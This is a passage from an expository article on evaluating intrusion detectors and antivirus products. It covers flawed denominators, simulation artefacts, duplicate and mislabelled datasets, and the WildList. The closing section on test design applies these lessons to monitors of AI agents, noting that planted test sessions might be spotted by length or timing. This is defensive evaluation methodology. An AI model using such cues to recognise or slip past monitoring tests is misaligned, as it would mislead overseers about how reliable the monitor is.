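| Discards 60,000 sessions of types it has no rules for, then judges the rest | 6,000 | 1.1% |

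The session detector's false alarm rate exactly meets DARPA's goal, the packet detector's is one-fiftieth of the goal, and the filtering detector's is 11 times the goal, yet the analyst gets the same 66 false alarms from each. The filtering detector's developer could also argue that discarding a session means judging it harmless, and count all 60,000 discarded sessions as correct decisions. Its rate would then fall to 0.1% with no change to the software.

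McHugh argues that the denominator should be the number of times the detector decided whether to raise an alarm. For the false-alarm rate, this means the decisions based on innocent data, and for the detection rate, the decisions based on data that contained traces of an intrusion. Both denominators depend on how the detector works, so an evaluator cannot set them without also dictating how detectors make their decisions.

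The denominator here is also circular, but in a different way. The laboratory's log recorded the attacks independently, but the detector's design still determined how many cases the traffic was divided into. A developer can lower the false-alarm rate by dividing innocent traffic more finely, just as a company can raise its reported catch rate by looking for fewer misses.

The choice of unit affects recall too, as it did in the counts of phishing sites. On one training day in 1998, a flooding attack produced most of 527,848 packets of a single type within about 15 minutes. In another attack that day, a user gained administrator rights in a single session. A detector that caught only the flood would have a recall on these two attacks of 50% if measured by attack and nearly 100% if measured by packet.

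Lippmann and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by counting each attack once, however many packets it used. A detector earned full credit for a break-in if it flagged any session belonging to the attack, but its credit for a flood or probe was the fraction of the attack's packets that it flagged. A detector that recognised a flood immediately but flagged only a tenth of its packets therefore scored 0.1, although it would have alerted an analyst as well as one that flagged every packet.

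In 1999 the laboratory stopped asking developers to label sessions. An alarm now needed only a time, a target and a score, and the laboratory reported false alarms per day instead of a percentage. This removed the dispute over cases but made the result depend on the volume of traffic. McHugh points out that changing the timestamps in the data could produce any rate. If someone compressed the ten days of test traffic into one, a detector with ten false alarms a day would have 100 that day, though its decisions would be the same.

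He traced the measure back to research on spotting words in recorded speech, where a military customer had reasoned that a listener would be overwhelmed above a certain rate of alarms. The number of false alarms per day therefore measures the analyst's workload, and for that purpose it is more useful than any percentage, provided that the tester also publishes the volume of traffic. McHugh would prefer to count all alarms, since true ones also take time to investigate. To measure the detector itself, he suggests requiring each system to report its decisions not to raise an alarm, so that a reader can at least see the denominator.

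### Attacks that the simulation gave away

Mahoney and Chan tested McHugh's suspicions about the background traffic by building a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It looked at a single byte of each packet that opens a connection, and raised an alarm if the byte had a value that never appeared in the training data. Their best version, which used one byte of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with only 43 false alarms in two weeks. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55%. (The comparison is rough, because each of those systems was scored on its own list of attacks.)

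The detector worked because the simulation included unrealistically few outside addresses. Only 29 opened connections to the base during the attack-free training weeks, whereas a real university server received connections from 24,924 over ten weeks, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recording. An unfamiliar address usually meant an attack on the simulated base, but on a public web server it usually means a new visitor. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the university server's traffic into the test data, their one-byte detector detected no attacks.

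They then repeated the test with more serious detectors, including four of their own. They judged a detection plausible if the feature that triggered it was related to how the attack worked.

| Detector | Caught on simulated traffic | Plausible | Caught on mixed traffic | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

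These figures allow 100 false alarms over the two test weeks. For NETAD, real traffic removed 53 of the 67 implausible detections, but also 34 of the 61 plausible ones. Recall fell partly because the accidental clues were gone, and partly because real traffic is so varied that genuine signs of an attack no longer stood out. Mahoney and Chan concede that their rules for plausibility are somewhat subjective. Their real traffic came from one server and contained some attacks of its own, which could have hidden a few of the simulated ones.

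Some apparent detections were probably luck. The 1999 rules counted an alarm as correct if it identified the right machine and went off during the attack or within 60 seconds of it. In one configuration, a detector called SPADE got credit for detecting six attacks under these rules. Five of those attacks produced none of the packets that SPADE examines, so something else must have triggered the alarms.

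*Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) found further oddities, including extreme variation over time. Such artefacts matter most for anomaly detectors, which react to anything unusual. Mahoney and Chan expect them to matter much less for signature detectors. Their analysis does not cover the logs from individual computers, which came from real machines and software.

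The finding that detectors miss new attacks holds up best against these criticisms. McHugh accepts it, and one of his reviewers observed that it hardly depends on the background traffic. The artefacts made attacks easier to catch, so they cannot explain a detection rate as low as 19%. But DARPA's researchers had been told to concentrate on detection methods rather than on covering every type of attack. When they analysed their misses, they found that many came from gaps they had left on purpose, so a finished product might have done better.

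### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Precision falls when violations are rare, and Axelsson calculated the effect on intrusion detectors. His hypothetical network has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten log records. If ten records make up one event, the detector must classify 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

| Recall | False-alarm rate per event | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
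|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

The false-alarm rate in the last row meets DARPA's goal of 0.1%, but 98% of the alarms are false. From studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson concluded that people would stop trusting an alarm system well before that point, perhaps when half its alarms were false. He therefore put the acceptable false-alarm rate at about one in 100,000 events. The best system in the 1998 evaluation came close to this, but several others he reviewed had between ten and 1,000 times too many false alarms. These comparisons have the same weaknesses as the tests behind them, including the unvalidated background traffic.

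This argument concerns precision. The detector in the last row misses no intrusions, but false alarms can still reduce the combined recall of the detector and the analyst. If the analyst has time to check only a quarter of the 102 alarms in that row and picks them at random, the analyst will notice an average of one of the four intrusions that occur every two days.

The number of false alarms at a given rate also depends on the unit of analysis. If the detector judged single log records instead of groups of ten, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. Some critics of Axelsson's figures argued that a detector which first discards irrelevant packets makes far fewer decisions, so a higher error rate on each is acceptable. McHugh thought this argument had some merit and was another reason to choose the unit before setting a target.

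### Errors in later datasets

The 1998 data remained in use after the evaluation ended. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) recounts how the organisers of a data-mining competition converted part of it into a table of connection records known as KDD Cup 99. KDD Cup 99 became the most widely used dataset for testing anomaly detectors. Its records were still based on simulated traffic, and the conversion added new problems.

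*A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) found that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Suppose the 100 attack records in a test set are one record of a flood, 75 copies of it, and 24 records of other attacks. A detector that recognises only the flood scores 76%. Without the copies, it scores one out of 25, or 4%. The duplicates also affect training, because a program that learns from the data gains most by getting the most common records right.

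Tavallaee and colleagues published a reduced version, NSL-KDD, without the duplicates. To make the test harder, they had 21 trained programs label every record and kept proportionally more of the records that many programs mislabelled. The University of New Brunswick, which distributes the data, describes each record's score as the number of programs, from 0 to 21, that labelled it correctly. Selecting records this way makes it easier to tell good detectors apart, but the mix of cases then depends on which records earlier detectors mislabelled. Recall on NSL-KDD is therefore not an estimate of recall on the original traffic, let alone on a real network. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE advises using the dataset "with reservations, if at all", because of its age and other potential flaws.

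Newer datasets have had labelling errors. CIC-IDS-2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains five days of traffic with scheduled attacks. A program grouped the packets into *flows*, each of which should correspond to one connection, and the creators labelled the flows using the attack schedule. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that the program often ended a flow too early. The last few packets of a connection then became a separate flow, which was labelled as an attack although it contained only the closing of the connection. Other flows were labelled as attacks although the attempt had delivered nothing harmful. Engelen and colleagues reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the data.

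Labels like these can raise or lower measured recall. When a detector sensibly passes a leftover flow, the result counts as a miss. A detector trained on the same data may instead learn to recognise leftover flows, which raises its measured recall even though those flows contain no attack. Lanvin and colleagues (2022) found the opposite error in the same dataset, where some attacks had no attack label, so detecting them counted as a false alarm. A fixed schedule of attacks ensures that the denominator doesn't depend on the detector, but the denominator can still be wrong.

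### Antivirus tests and the WildList

Antivirus testers took their denominator from a list of threats that people had encountered. In 1993 the researcher Joe Wells began publishing the *WildList*, which named viruses that were infecting ordinary computers, not those found only in researchers' collections. Volunteers sent in reports and samples of viruses they had come across, and a virus joined the main list when at least two volunteers had reported it. From 1998 the magazine Virus Bulletin gave its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on the list and raised no false alarms on a set of clean files.

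Many of the volunteers worked for antivirus companies or had close ties to them, and participating companies could obtain the samples. A vendor therefore knew most of the test viruses in advance and had time to add a signature for each one. The award showed that a product was keeping up with known threats, which was worth checking because well-known products sometimes failed. But the test could not measure what share of all viruses a product detected.

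Suppose 1,000 viruses are circulating and the antivirus companies have together discovered 600. Every company adds signatures for all 600, so every product scores 100% on a test that uses those 600, although none detects more than 60% of the viruses in circulation. The denominator depends on what the industry as a whole has noticed rather than on any single product, so the test looks independent, but it omits any virus that every company missed. Customers who sent in suspicious files reduced this problem, but they could report only infections they had noticed.

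The list also became less representative. It was built around viruses and worms, which copy themselves, while criminals increasingly used programs that do not spread on their own and replaced them within days. A threat might be gone by the time two volunteers had reported a sample and the list had appeared. Testers turned to larger and fresher collections. In 2009 Virus Bulletin added a test that included samples first seen after the vendors had submitted their products, so no vendor could have written signatures for them in advance. Lincoln Laboratory had separated old attacks from new ones in the same way a decade earlier.

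### Making a test that others can check

A published attack log, with the time and target of every attack and each system's response to it, lets other people recalculate the results. US export restrictions kept the 1998 data from Axelsson, so he could not check his suspicion that the unchanging background traffic had made the detectors look better than they were. McHugh wanted to know whether grouping the attacks differently would change the ranking of the systems, but the public reports did not give results for individual systems. Mahoney and Chan had the traffic and the labels, and they found a flaw that affected their own earlier work. The log has to stay secret until the test is over, and once it is published, its attacks are no longer new.

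Testers need to report recall separately for familiar and new attacks, because the overall figure depends on the mix they choose. With the averages from 1999, a test in which 90% of the attacks are familiar would give an overall recall of 67%, and one in which 10% are familiar would give 24%. Separating the two requires a record of which attacks each developer has already seen. For a monitor of AI agents, a new type of violation would be one missing from the monitor's training data, its written instructions and every test its developers used to improve it.

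Testers have to fix the unit of counting and the rule for matching alarms to attacks before the test. Suppose an attack lasts ten minutes and the rule allows a minute's leeway on either side, as in 1999. A detector that raises alarms at random on the target machine, averaging one an hour, will "catch" the attack about 18% of the time. A tester can measure how often such chance matches occur by shifting all of a detector's alarms by several hours and scoring them again, since any matches that remain are coincidences.

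The labels need checking even when a script generated the attacks. If ten of 100 scheduled attacks never ran because of a fault, a perfect detector will score 90%, and one that has learned to recognise the faulty script may score 100%. Testers should confirm that each attack took place and look for unscheduled attacks in the traffic labelled harmless. Another useful check is to run a detector that ignores almost everything relevant, like the one that read a single byte. A company testing a monitor on planted sessions could try to pick them out by their length or starting time alone. If that works, the monitor may be relying on the same clue.
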